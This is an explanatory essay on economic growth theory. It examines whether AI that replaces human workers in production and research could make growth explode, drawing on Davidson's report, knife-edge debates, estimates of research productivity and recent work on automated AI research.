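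The argument is weaker in Roodman's model, where research uses output instead of people. More output then leads to more research even if population does not grow in response. With a capital share of 0.4, growth keeps accelerating after the demographic transition unless the parameter for returns to research is below −0.67. Roodman's estimate from data since 10,000 BCE is 0.2, which would mean growth should still be accelerating. If the data start in 1000 CE, the estimate is −1.3, and growth becomes steady.

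Davidson prefers the lower figure because frontier growth has not accelerated for 120 years. This is a sensible way to choose a parameter, but it relies on the fact that acceleration stopped, so the result cannot confirm that birth rates were the reason it stopped. In this model, acceleration stops only if population no longer responds to output and research is hard enough. Davidson accepts that diminishing returns to research may be part of the explanation.

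### The knife-edge problem

The end of acceleration and the steady growth near 2 percent that followed need separate explanations. In many models, growth is constant only if a parameter has one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. The research equation from the first section shows the difficulty. Suppose the number of researchers never changes and technology initially grows by 2 percent a year.

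| φ | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 400 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1.1% | Falls toward zero |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | Stays at 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.5% | 10% | Becomes infinite after 500 years |

Davidson sees no reason why φ should be exactly 1, since that would require two unrelated effects to cancel exactly. Earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, but the easy ideas run out.

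Models without a research sector have the same weakness. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, workers become more productive as firms accumulate machines. Growth is constant only if doubling the machines per worker exactly doubles each worker's productivity. If doubling the machines multiplies productivity by 1.9, growth dies out, and if it multiplies productivity by 2.1, output becomes infinite. Robert Solow remarked that anyone counting on such luck would have to believe in the tooth fairy. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, growth comes from skills, and it is constant only if a person who knows twice as much learns exactly twice as fast.

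In 2007, the economist Jakub Growiec proved that constant exponential growth requires a knife-edge condition in a very wide class of models. But such a condition can be well justified. For example, Romer's rule that an identical second factory exactly doubles production is a knife-edge condition, and nobody considers it a suspicious coincidence. In private discussions with Davidson, Growiec agreed that his proof does not make every such condition implausible. Growiec's later paper, *Knife-Edge Conditions in the Modeling of Long-Run Growth Regularities*, extends the result to other regular patterns, including logistic growth, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. The theorem therefore does not favor a neat law of slowing growth over constant growth.

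The table also suggests a limit to the objection, because a forecast of growth to 2100 only requires φ to be close to 1, not exactly 1. With φ at 0.9 or 1.1, growth changes by half a percentage point or less in a century, which would be hard to notice in real data.

The number of researchers is a more serious problem for this position. If φ is close to 1, the growth rate should be roughly proportional to research effort. Jones pointed out in 1995 that research effort had grown enormously over the previous century, while the growth rate had not risen. A value of φ well below 1 easily explains this.

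### An attempt to escape the knife edge

Other economists explain the same fact by supposing that a larger population develops more products. If the population and the number of products both double, each product still has the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell calls these second-wave endogenous models and describes them as the main rival to semi-endogenous ones. The difference matters this century because incomes in a second-wave model can keep growing at a constant rate after population growth stops.

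The usual versions need two exact values, one to keep the number of products proportional to population and the other to make each product improve at a constant rate. In *Robust endogenous growth* (2018), Pietro Peretto tries to do without them. In Davidson's summary of the model, firms' investment in better technology has increasing returns, so growth would explode if the number of firms were fixed and they invested a constant fraction of output. But high profits attract new firms, which spread investment more thinly and slow the improvement of each firm's technology. Together, these two effects produce constant growth over a range of parameter values, not just at exact ones.

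Davidson studied the model closely and doubted that it succeeds, because he suspected that it hides a knife-edge assumption. Peretto assumes that the fixed cost a firm must pay to produce anything is proportional to the firm's level of technology. He confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if this cost instead rose with technology to the power of 0.9. Strict proportionality may still be reasonable, since fixed costs might otherwise eventually make up either none or all of a firm's costs.

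Davidson also objected to the model's implication that banning new products while investing steadily in existing ones would make output infinite in finite time. He added that the model requires markets to keep fragmenting, whereas a few firms dominate industries such as search engines and chip production. The paper appeared in the *European Economic Review* in September 2018, and Peretto had presented a version at a conference in 2016, but Davidson dated it to 2020 and noted that economists had had little time to examine it.

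The first of these objections led Trammell to a stronger result. In almost all second-wave models, an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products fast enough. Each remaining product would have more researchers, and large enough quantities of these products would make up for the lost variety. Any country could have tried this, and it is hard to believe that they all missed the opportunity.

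Trammell found one exception, Alwyn Young's 1998 model, in which extra researchers working on the same product soon add very little. In a reply to a reader, Trammell wrote that Peretto avoids the knife-edge problem but makes the problem with variety worse. Trammell thinks that research getting harder explains most of the long fall in progress per researcher, but warns against relying on semi-endogenous models alone when many growth theorists prefer the alternative.

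### Why growth may slow

Davidson puts about 75 percent of his weight on semi-endogenous models as the explanation for steady growth in the twentieth century. These models also have a knife-edge condition, since growth is constant only if the number of researchers grows exponentially. That number did grow roughly exponentially, and Jones gave a simple reason in 1997: people reproduce in proportion to their number. If φ drifts between −3 and 1, growth in these models changes but neither explodes nor stops.

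This explanation fits the twentieth century only loosely, because population growth was already falling while incomes kept rising at about the same rate. Davidson attributes the steady rise in incomes mainly to other sources of research effort. He cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that the rising share of workers in research accounts for 58 percent of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20 percent. More countries also reached the frontier, and women and minorities gained access to jobs that employers had denied them.

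These changes can explain past growth, but most of them cannot continue indefinitely. The share of workers in research cannot exceed 100 percent, and the United Nations projections that Davidson used in 2021 show population growth slowing greatly by 2100. The number of researchers will then grow more slowly, and so will income.

Suppose φ is −1 and the number of researchers stops growing when technology is improving by 2 percent a year. The rate of improvement falls to 1 percent after 25 years and to about 0.5 percent after 80. By then technology has roughly doubled, whereas at a steady 2 percent it would have increased almost fivefold. Davidson cites a semi-endogenous projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45 percent a year until 2100, even without slower population growth.

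Such an economy still grows, so "stagnation" can mean several things. Christian Groth and colleagues point out that a range of possibilities lies between exponential growth and complete stagnation. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, dispute the forecast, arguing that models in which innovation sustains growth without a rising population are more general than the knife-edge criticism suggests, and that economists were wrong to infer stagnation from falling fertility.

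Davidson accepts that they may be right. He gives a probability of about 20 percent that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100, and elsewhere about 25 percent that frontier income will continue to grow at roughly 2 percent. He concedes that he did not review every growth model and that economists may not have discovered the mechanism behind steady growth.

Davidson finds no convincing reason for growth to stay constant, so he treats the past century as a possible transition and takes a lasting slowdown as seriously as an explosion. Semi-endogenous models predict slower growth if research continues to depend on the number of people, and explosive growth if machines can replace people in producing both goods and ideas.

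## What growth models predict when machines can replace workers

Davidson begins his main argument by imagining that Google announces it has developed "AI robots" that can do any human job for less than it costs to employ a person. Total labor is then the number of people plus the number of robots, and an economy can add robots by investing output, as it does with other machines. The number of robots, R, changes each year by investment minus depreciation, sY − δR, as in the usual equation for capital. More output leads to more labor, as it did before birth rates fell, so the old feedback loop can run again with robots in place of people.

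The feedback loop could be stronger this time. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates only if land's share of income is below about a third. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the relevant models by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), natural resources now earn less than 5 percent of income. Even with a share of 10 percent and the same pessimistic φ of −2.1, each doubling of labor would raise the growth rate by about 60 percent. Roodman's model gives a similar result. If labor responds to output and land's exponent is 0.1, growth accelerates as long as his parameter for returns to research is above −9, and twentieth-century data suggest it is about −3. The number of robots also isn't limited by how many children people can raise.

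Economists more often treat AI as a form of capital. If software could do the user's job, extra laptops would remain useful even without more people to use them. Davidson therefore took standard models of modern growth and changed only their assumption about how well capital can replace labor. This approach also covers machines that only partly replace people.

### Capital in both production and research

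The first model uses Cobb–Douglas functions for production and for research:

Y = A^η K^α L^γ W^(1−α−γ)

yearly addition to A = A^φ K^β S^λ W^(1−β−λ)

L is the number of workers in production, S is the number of researchers, and W is a fixed supply of land or natural resources. The exponent η measures how strongly technology raises output. Davidson added W to an existing model to make it more conservative. If the numbers of workers and researchers do not depend on output, growth keeps accelerating when

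ηβ/(1−α) > 1 − φ

Trammell found an error in the report's proof of this condition and supplied a corrected one. Trammell and Korinek also give a shortcut that explains where the condition comes from:

1. Suppose capital stays roughly proportional to output. With labor and land constant, K is proportional to A^η K^α, and therefore to A^(η/(1−α)).
2. According to the research equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(φ−1) K^β.
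3. Substituting the first result into the second makes the growth rate proportional to A raised to the power ηβ/(1−α) − (1−φ). If this exponent is positive, better technology leads to faster growth.

The left side of the condition measures the strength of the loop from technology to output to capital and back to research, and the right side measures how quickly research gets harder.

Davidson sets η at 1 and φ at −2, and uses a recent capital share of 0.4 for both α and β. The left side is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the right side is 3, so the condition fails, which is consistent with the absence of acceleration today. It would hold if the capital share in both production and research passed 0.75, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. Davidson thought this unlikely within two decades but possible by 2100. He cites a rise in the capital share of 5 percent in 20 years. Even if he means percentage points, the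 remaining 35 points would take 140 years at that pace, so reaching 0.75 by 2100 would require a much faster rise.

Full automation changes the result because labor's exponent is added to capital's. If the fixed input keeps an exponent of 0.1, α and β are both 0.9, and the left side is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which is well above 3. The condition would hold for any φ above −8. Partial automation could also be enough. Labor's exponent in this example starts at 0.5, and machines would need to take over 70 percent of it to bring capital's to 0.75.

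Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a slightly lower threshold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). In their model, research uses output directly, and growth accelerates if the exponent on accumulable inputs in production is above 0.68. The similarity between the two thresholds is weaker support than it appears, because both calculations rely on Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast American research has become harder.

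### Four cases

Davidson also considers the more general function from the first section, with an elasticity of substitution σ that can differ between production and research. As capital accumulates and the number of people stays constant, only labor (L) matters in the long run if σ is below 1, and only capital (K) matters if σ is above 1.

In the table below, η is 1 and φ is −2. The exponents α and β now describe the effect of increasing capital and labor together. They equal 1 if a second identical factory exactly doubles production, and are lower if land is scarce.

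| Where σ is above 1 | Condition for lasting acceleration | No fixed input (α = β = 1) | Fixed input with an exponent of 0.1 (α = β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | φ > 1 | No | No |
| Production only | α ≥ 1 or φ > 1 | Yes | No |
| Research only | ηβ > 1 − φ | No (1 against 3) | No (0.9 against 3) |
| Production and research | ηβ/(1−α) > 1 − φ | Yes | Yes (9 against 3) |

If machines replace workers in production but not in research, whether growth accelerates depends only on whether any input, such as land, is in fixed supply. If they replace workers in both, growth accelerates even with a fixed supply of land. If they replace only researchers, growth would accelerate only if φ were above 0.

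The table shows whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. In the second row, a constant number of human researchers still makes all the discoveries. With φ at −2, each doubling of technology takes eight times as long as the one before. If there is no fixed input, growth rises forever, but perhaps very slowly.

Trammell and Korinek reach broadly the same results in their survey. Automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. If machines also do research, output becomes infinite at a finite date in nearly all the semi-endogenous models they consider. Part of their reasoning is that inventors profit most from making workers more productive as long as labor is the scarce input, but profit most from improving the machines once machines can do the work. They do not assign probabilities to these outcomes.

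### Growth from capital alone

Faster research is not essential to the argument. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined the idea that computing could eventually make growth accelerate sharply, and also looked for signs of this in economic statistics. In his growth model, technology improves at a constant rate g, whatever happens to the economy, and makes capital more productive:

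Y = F(AK, L)

If σ is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent as capital accumulates, and output approaches AK. Capital then grows at the rate sA − δ. Since A grows exponentially, the economy's growth rate eventually does too, rising without limit, although output remains finite on every date. If technology stopped improving at some level A*, growth would continue at sA* − δ.

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. For the economy to grow 30 percent a year, A must then be 1.75, which means each dollar of capital must produce $1.75 of output a year. The United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion in 2024, and Erdil and Besiroglu put its capital stock at $70 trillion. Each dollar of American capital therefore goes with about 40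 cents of output a year, produced with the help of 165 million people. Machines working without people would have to produce more than four times as much per dollar of capital.

Growth could also rise slowly. For capital growth to go from 5 to 30 percent a year, A must rise to 3.5 times its initial level. That takes 63 years if technology improves by 2 percent a year, and 13 years if it improves by 10 percent.

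For the same reason, a σ above 1 does not by itself bring explosive growth. In the first section's example, where σ is 2, each additional machine eventually adds only 0.09 units of output. Investing a fifth of that adds 1.8 percent to the number of machines each year, while 5 percent wear out, so capital stops growing. Technology would have to improve almost threefold for capital to keep growing without more workers, and about 19-fold for it to grow by 30 percent a year. Even if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, 30 percent growth would require a nearly sixfold improvement. The report's derivations assume that people save enough for capital to keep growing. Whether σ exceeds 1 therefore matters for the distant future, but growth in this century depends more on how much a machine can produce relative to what it costs.

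Davidson gets the same result as Nordhaus if technology makes capital and labor more productive together. If it improves only labor, growth rises to a fixed level and stays there. (The report prints this last variant as F(AK, L), the same formula as Nordhaus's own model. This appears to be a mistake for F(K, AL).)

Very rich people might also stop saving, which would end the process. Trammell and Korinek calculate that saving would not fall fast enough to prevent acceleration, because the return on investment rises with A. This would not hold if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

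### Land as a brake

Hanson had analyzed this question long before Davidson. Davidson presents a simplified version of his model, in which land is fixed and technology again improves at a rate set from outside:

Y = (AK)^α L^β W^(1−α−β)

If the population is constant and A grows at the rate g, output grows at α times the sum of g and capital's growth rate. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so output grows at αg/(1−α). Automation moves part of labor's exponent to capital. The next table starts from exponents of 0.4 for capital, 0.5 for labor and 0.1 for land.

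| Part of labor's exponent that machines take over | Exponent on capital | Growth of output if technology improves by 1% a year | Improvement in technology needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.67% | 45% a year |
| Half | 0.65 | 1.9% | 16% a year |
| Nine-tenths | 0.85 | 5.7% | 5.3% a year |
| All | 0.90 | 9% | 3.3% a year |

Full automation raises growth more than thirteenfold, from 0.67g to 9g. Most of the increase comes from the last few steps, when 1 − α is small and even a small change in it has a large effect on growth. Land's share matters for the same reason. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.1, growth after full automation is 19g, and technology has to improve by only 1.6 percent a year.

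Davidson notes that the increase is somewhat smaller if technology improves all inputs and not just capital. Growth is then g/(1−α). If technology improves by 1.4 percent a year, as in the first section's example, a fully automated economy would grow by 14 percent a year with a land exponent of 0.1 and by 28 percent with an exponent of 0.05. Both rates are below the threshold for explosive growth, so in this conservative model full automation has to come with somewhat faster technological progress to reach it. Trammell and Korinek use the same formula with a land share of 5 percent, and growth increases more than tenfold when automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent.

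Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also treated computers as a separate input, because their prices were falling much faster than those of other capital. He gave labor an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02, and all other capital, including education, 0.5. These add up to less than 1, so doubling all three inputs would less than double output. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Without intelligent machines, the model economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Once computers can do every job, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months.

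About nine-tenths of the second figure comes from falling computer prices. If prices halved every ten years, Hanson's formula would give about 12.5 percent growth. For growth to reach 30 percent, prices would have to halve roughly every three years.

Hanson also considered what would happen if customers insisted on human service in some jobs. If people kept work worth a fifth of labor's original exponent, the economy would double in 27 months, with growth of about 31 percent, just above Davidson's threshold. He used another version of the model, in which methods improve with production experience, to show how sensitive such forecasts can be. Reducing labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth path. Nobody can measure labor's role in the economy to a hundredth, so this version's exact forecasts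 are of little use. Hanson preferred the version with technology set outside the model because its forecasts are more conservative. But he also assumed that capital never wears out and that new machines are available immediately, and both assumptions make growth faster.

Output could grow without raising wages. In Hanson's model, wages rise while computers do only a few jobs, but fall as fast as computer prices once computers can replace anyone. People could still become richer if they owned a constant fraction of the capital. Trammell and Korinek find that labor's share of income usually falls toward zero, although wages may rise or fall.

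### The objection that output cannot be infinite

Several of these models, like Roodman's, imply that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Robert Solow objected to growth theories with this implication. He could accept that a quantity would eventually pass every limit, but not that it would pass "any stated bound before Christmas". On this view, a model with such an absurd implication gives no reason to expect explosive growth.

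Davidson answers, as he does for Roodman's model, that physical limits will eventually make the equations useless, but perhaps not for a long time. He adds that some of the models never produce infinite output. In Nordhaus's model, growth is unlimited but output is always finite, and in Hanson's, growth is constant after the transition. Even if physical limits stopped all improvement in technology, a fully automated economy could keep growing at sA* − δ for as long as it could keep building machines.

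This is a good answer to Solow's objection, because a forecast of 30 percent growth doesn't depend on what the equations imply about infinity. But the equations also cannot tell us where they stop working, and that could be at 10 percent growth as easily as at 1,000 percent. Davidson's comparison with Newtonian mechanics is too generous here. Physicists had tested Newton's laws very thoroughly at low speeds, whereas nobody has ever observed an economy in which capital can replace labor in general. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this kind of extrapolation as a reason for caution. They nevertheless put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, which is higher than Davidson's estimate. (Open Philanthropy supported their work too.)

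Davidson finds that AI robots would raise growth in every model in this group, and would make it keep accelerating in all but the conservative one with fixed land. This agreement is not strong evidence either, because the models share their most important assumptions: output can be turned into machines, machines can do the work of people, and little else is scarce. If one of these assumptions is wrong, most of the models are wrong.

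### How capable the AI must be

The models suggest different thresholds that AI would have to meet. In the Cobb–Douglas version, AI has to push capital's share past a tipping point. Davidson gives this limited weight because the tipping point disappears when σ is allowed to vary. He gives more weight to the condition that σ rises above 1, although it assumes machines could replace every kind of worker equally well. He relies most on models that divide work into tasks, where growth depends on how quickly machines take over successive tasks.

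Davidson thinks that for explosive growth, AI would have to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use, but would not have to be a perfect substitute for people. As a rough threshold he uses a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker can do remotely. Because a virtual worker has no body, this threshold depends on his belief that such AI would soon lead to the necessary robots. He states this belief in the report but does not argue for it, and he was not confident that AI without a body would be enough.

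The cost of the machines matters as much as their abilities. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year with no technological progress at all. Labor has an exponent of 0.7 in their model, and investment can add both ordinary capital and AI workers. The condition is that an AI worker as productive as the average American costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that people save. They estimate the cost as follows:

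1. The human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. This is a best guess by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's.
2. A dollar spent on AI hardware buys about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a cost of about $15,000.

At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which is normal for Western countries and well below what several East Asian countries have reached. The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the same saving rate would produce growth of about 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that capital wears out at far less than 30 percent a year. If it wore out at 20 percent, people would have to save about a third of output.

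Trammell and Korinek point out that full automation might eventually arrive even if robots never became cheaper. If a machine that does all human work can be built, however expensive, rising wages will one day make it worth buying. A machine that cost 20 times too much today would become profitable in about 150 years if wages rose by 2 percent a year.

### How long capital takes to build up

Growth would reach 30 percent only after AI robots became numerous enough to add noticeably to the human workforce. In the models Davidson studied, this could take a few decades from the first robot's sale, so he provisionally assumed that explosive growth could begin by 2100 only if a virtual worker existed by 2080. He considered this 20-year allowance cautious and expected the actual delay to be years rather than decades.

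The delay depends on how many robots there are at the start and how fast their number grows. If they start at 1 percent of the human workforce, they will match it in 48 years at 10 percent growth a year, in 18 years at 30 percent, and in less than 7 years if their number doubles every year.

Computing power has recently grown faster than any of these rates. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the brain. They also estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, the chips could support as many virtual workers as there are people in the American labor force in less than three and a half years. This supports Davidson's view that the delay could be short, at least for work done on a computer. But the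 growth started from a small base. Spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of American GDP, and it cannot keep growing much faster than the economy forever. The estimate also covers only chips, while physical work would require robots, factories and power plants.

Construction delays may matter less than they seem to. When Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that investment takes several years to turn into working machines, the growth rate in their model fell only slightly. Their calculation spreads each year's investment over the following years, but it does not include any rise in the price of machines when firms try to build many at once.

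Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model that anyone can run online, includes such costs. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, with better software counted as additional computing power. This lets AI perform a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for each one. The additional output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and what to invest in to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

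Users of *GATE* can add a resource in fixed supply, limit how efficient hardware can become, or make investors uncertain about how much computing power full automation requires. That uncertainty would probably reduce investment and slow automation. Users can also choose whether all displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the workforce for good.

The simulation's results depend on these settings, so there is no single forecast to compare with Davidson's. *GATE* omits all technological progress unrelated to AI, which makes growth slower. But it also leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that a planner coordinates investment, which probably makes growth faster. Its list of tasks is fixed, although new kinds of work could appear as machines take over old ones.

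## Whether automated research can outrun ideas getting harder to find

In most of the models that produce explosive growth, machines take over both production and research. But AI might learn to do research long before robots can repair roofs or look after patients. Whether automated research could then restore accelerating growth by itself depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

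### How quickly research gets harder

Davidson takes his main estimate from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study that first appeared as a working paper in 2017. It divides growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved. This calculation defines an idea as anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

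For the United States as a whole, they measure the results of research by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. They measure effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property, including software and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year.

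If second-wave growth models are right, research on each product could still be as productive as ever, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual products. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. These cases may not be typical, but research productivity also fell in more than 85 percent of firms in a broader, lower-quality sample.

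In the research equation from the first section, research productivity equals A^(φ−1), where A is the level of technology. Davidson reports the study's estimate for the American economy as φ = −2.1, so each 1 percent improvement in technology lowers research productivity by about 3.1 percent. Once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times the original research effort. After a second doubling, it takes more than 70 times.

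This estimate assumes that research effort substantially affects growth, which the data cannot test. Effort rose and growth did not, which could mean either that ideas got harder to find or that the additional spending had little to do with growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) points out that Bloom and colleagues make this assumption and that neither their paper nor their data supports it. Someone who rejects the assumption has little reason to trust the estimate, and can reasonably doubt that ideas are getting harder to find at all.

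Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If this is right, a φ estimated from TFP partly measures how hard it is to get inventions into use. AI that only invented things would not remove that difficulty.

### If machines do only the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider an economy in which machines do all the research and people make all the goods. (The two Joneses are Benjamin, who later reviewed Davidson's report, and Charles.) The model has two main equations:

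Y = AL

yearly addition to A = A^φ K

Capital, K, now does the work of researchers. The effect of automation follows in three steps:

1. If the number of workers is constant, output is proportional to A.
2. People create capital by investing output. Suppose capital stays roughly proportional to output, and therefore to A.
3. The growth rate of technology is A^(φ−1)K. Replacing K with A makes it proportional to A^φ.

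Growth therefore accelerates only if φ is above 0, and output then becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is below 0, growth slows even though machines do all the research. With φ at −2.1, each doubling of technology reduces the growth rate by 77 percent, for example from 2 percent to less than 0.5 percent. With a fixed number of human researchers, the same doubling would cut it further, to about 0.23 percent.

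Aghion and colleagues call this obstacle "search limits", and whether AI could overcome it depends on why research gets harder. One reason is the burden of knowledge: as science advances, people need more years of study to reach the frontier. Inventors now work in larger teams and file their first patents at a later age. A machine that can absorb far more existing knowledge may not have this problem. The other reason is that people find the easiest ideas first. Aghion and colleagues argue that AI could be much better at finding ideas without changing which ideas there are to find.

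### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts that machines could take over research without causing explosive growth, but he expects that they would cause it, for four reasons. One is that growth would rise at least temporarily while machines were taking over.

The research equation gives the size of this boost. Suppose technology is improving by 1.4 percent a year when machines raise research effort a hundredfold overnight, after which effort stays at the new level. Growth is a hundred times as fast at first. With φ at −2.1, it falls below 30 percent after about a year and slows to about 6 percent after five years and about 3 percent after ten. After 23 years it is back at 1.4 percent, and technology has become 4.4 times as good, which would otherwise have taken more than a century. Despite this large gain, only the first year counts as explosive growth. The example assumes that a hundred times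 as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. If they often duplicate one another's work, the initial boost is smaller.

A longer boost requires research effort to keep growing. Aghion and colleagues describe how this could happen before automation is complete. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially. For technology to improve by 30 percent a year, effective effort would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3 (1.3^3.1) each year.

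This rate is very high, but Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia chips has recently grown almost exactly as fast. Steeply diminishing returns would therefore not rule out explosive growth if machines could do every kind of research, including experiments, and their number kept growing as fast as computing power has, though both conditions are hard to meet.

Davidson also suggests that φ could rise, because some studies find values above 0, AI assistance might make research more productive, and progress may be hard for a time and then become easier. The burden of knowledge gives some reason to think he could be right. But Bloom and colleagues' estimate does not separate that burden from the exhaustion of easy ideas, so nobody knows how much of the decline in research productivity AI could reverse. If the difficulty of research varies over time, it could also increase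 before it falls.

Davidson is most convinced by the reply that automated research would soon lead to automated production. Finding ways for machines to do more tasks is a kind of research, so AIs doing research could work on robots as well as new medicines. Once machines do both research and production, growth accelerates even with φ at −2.1, as in the previous section.

This is a good reason to doubt that an economy with automated research would depend on human workers forever. In the example above, AI would make a century of ordinary progress in 23 years, which would very likely include much better robots. But this reply also implies that automated research is not enough by itself. Machines would still have to be built and put to work in every essential part of production, and the equations don't show how long that would take.

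Critics accept less of this argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the sharp fall in research productivity is a severe problem for forecasts based on self-reinforcing research. Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces explosive growth despite that fall, but the paper says it does so only by making "a few mammoth assumptions". Both sides use the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, so they disagree mostly about the rest of the model.

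### Returns to research on chips and software

Davidson also replies that φ may be above 0 in the industries that matter most, even if it is below 0 in the economy as a whole. If research on chips and AI software has good enough returns, the number of AI systems could grow at an accelerating rate. Those systems could then work on problems in every other industry. Davidson cites estimates of φ = 0.8 for computer hardware, from Bloom and colleagues, and φ = 0.85 for machine-learning software, from data collected by Tamay Besiroglu.

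The figure for hardware is consistent with the 18-fold increase in the number of chip researchers because chips improved so much over the same period. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year while chip density grew by about 35 percent a year. Each 1 percent gain in density therefore lowered research productivity by only about 0.2 percent, which gives a φ of 0.8.

The next table compares the three estimates. The last column assumes that research effort grows in proportion to technology, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

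| Field | φ | Research effort needed to keep the growth rate after a doubling | Growth rate after a doubling if effort also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (TFP) | −2.1 | 8.6 times as much | 0.23 times as high |
| Computer hardware | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much | 1.74 times as high |
| Machine-learning software | 0.85 | 1.11 times as much | 1.80 times as high |

The doublings in the table differ in value. Chip density doubles about every two years, while TFP takes about fifty years to double at 1.4 percent growth. Good returns in chip research show that better chips remain easy to obtain, but are weak evidence of how much those chips add to the economy. Davidson uses the figures only to show that a negative φ for the whole economy doesn't settle the question.

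Software is a special case because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest version of this loop, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, so progress accelerates if φ for software is above 0. This is the same condition as in the search-limits model, but here it applies to only one industry, and the loop does not require more machines.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how to estimate whether this condition holds by dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research inputs have grown. If the ratio is above 1, returns are high enough for the loop to accelerate. For the whole American economy, φ = −2.1 corresponds to a ratio of 0.32.

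*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold each year. The ratio also depends on how fast inputs grow, as the next table shows, so this estimate is not decisive on its own.

| Yearly growth of research inputs | Ratio if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Does the software loop accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.6 | Yes |
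| Sixfold | 1.0 | No, progress stays exponential |
| Tenfold | 0.8 | No |

It is unclear what to count as an input, because AI companies have hired more researchers and also given them far more computing power for experiments. Part of the past progress came from having more chips each year, so someone who counts only the people will get a high ratio and may conclude that automated researchers would cause an explosion. If the number of chips is fixed, those researchers have to share them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing power and data among the things that may slow software progress. Epoch AI adds that research cannot always proceed in parallel. Some experiments can't be designed until earlier ones finish, however many researchers are available.

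Another objection, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that the standard model treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper replaces it with a model that has two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets a given amount of computing power do more work on tasks AI can already perform, much like an increase in population. Greater capability expands the set of research tasks AI can perform. A φ estimated from efficiency alone therefore leaves out capability, which is a large part of what the loop requires.

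Later assessments of software are less confident than a φ of 0.85 would suggest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, about 80 percent for one in which AI increases chip production, and a higher chance for all three together. These figures are judgments based on qualitative arguments, not statistical estimates. They suggest that acceleration is more likely if output also pays for new chips and factories, though building these takes longer than improving software.

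### AI that does AI research

When Davidson wrote his report, automated AI research was hypothetical. AI companies now use their own systems for a growing part of their research. In *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finished without help 46 percent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for serving models to users.

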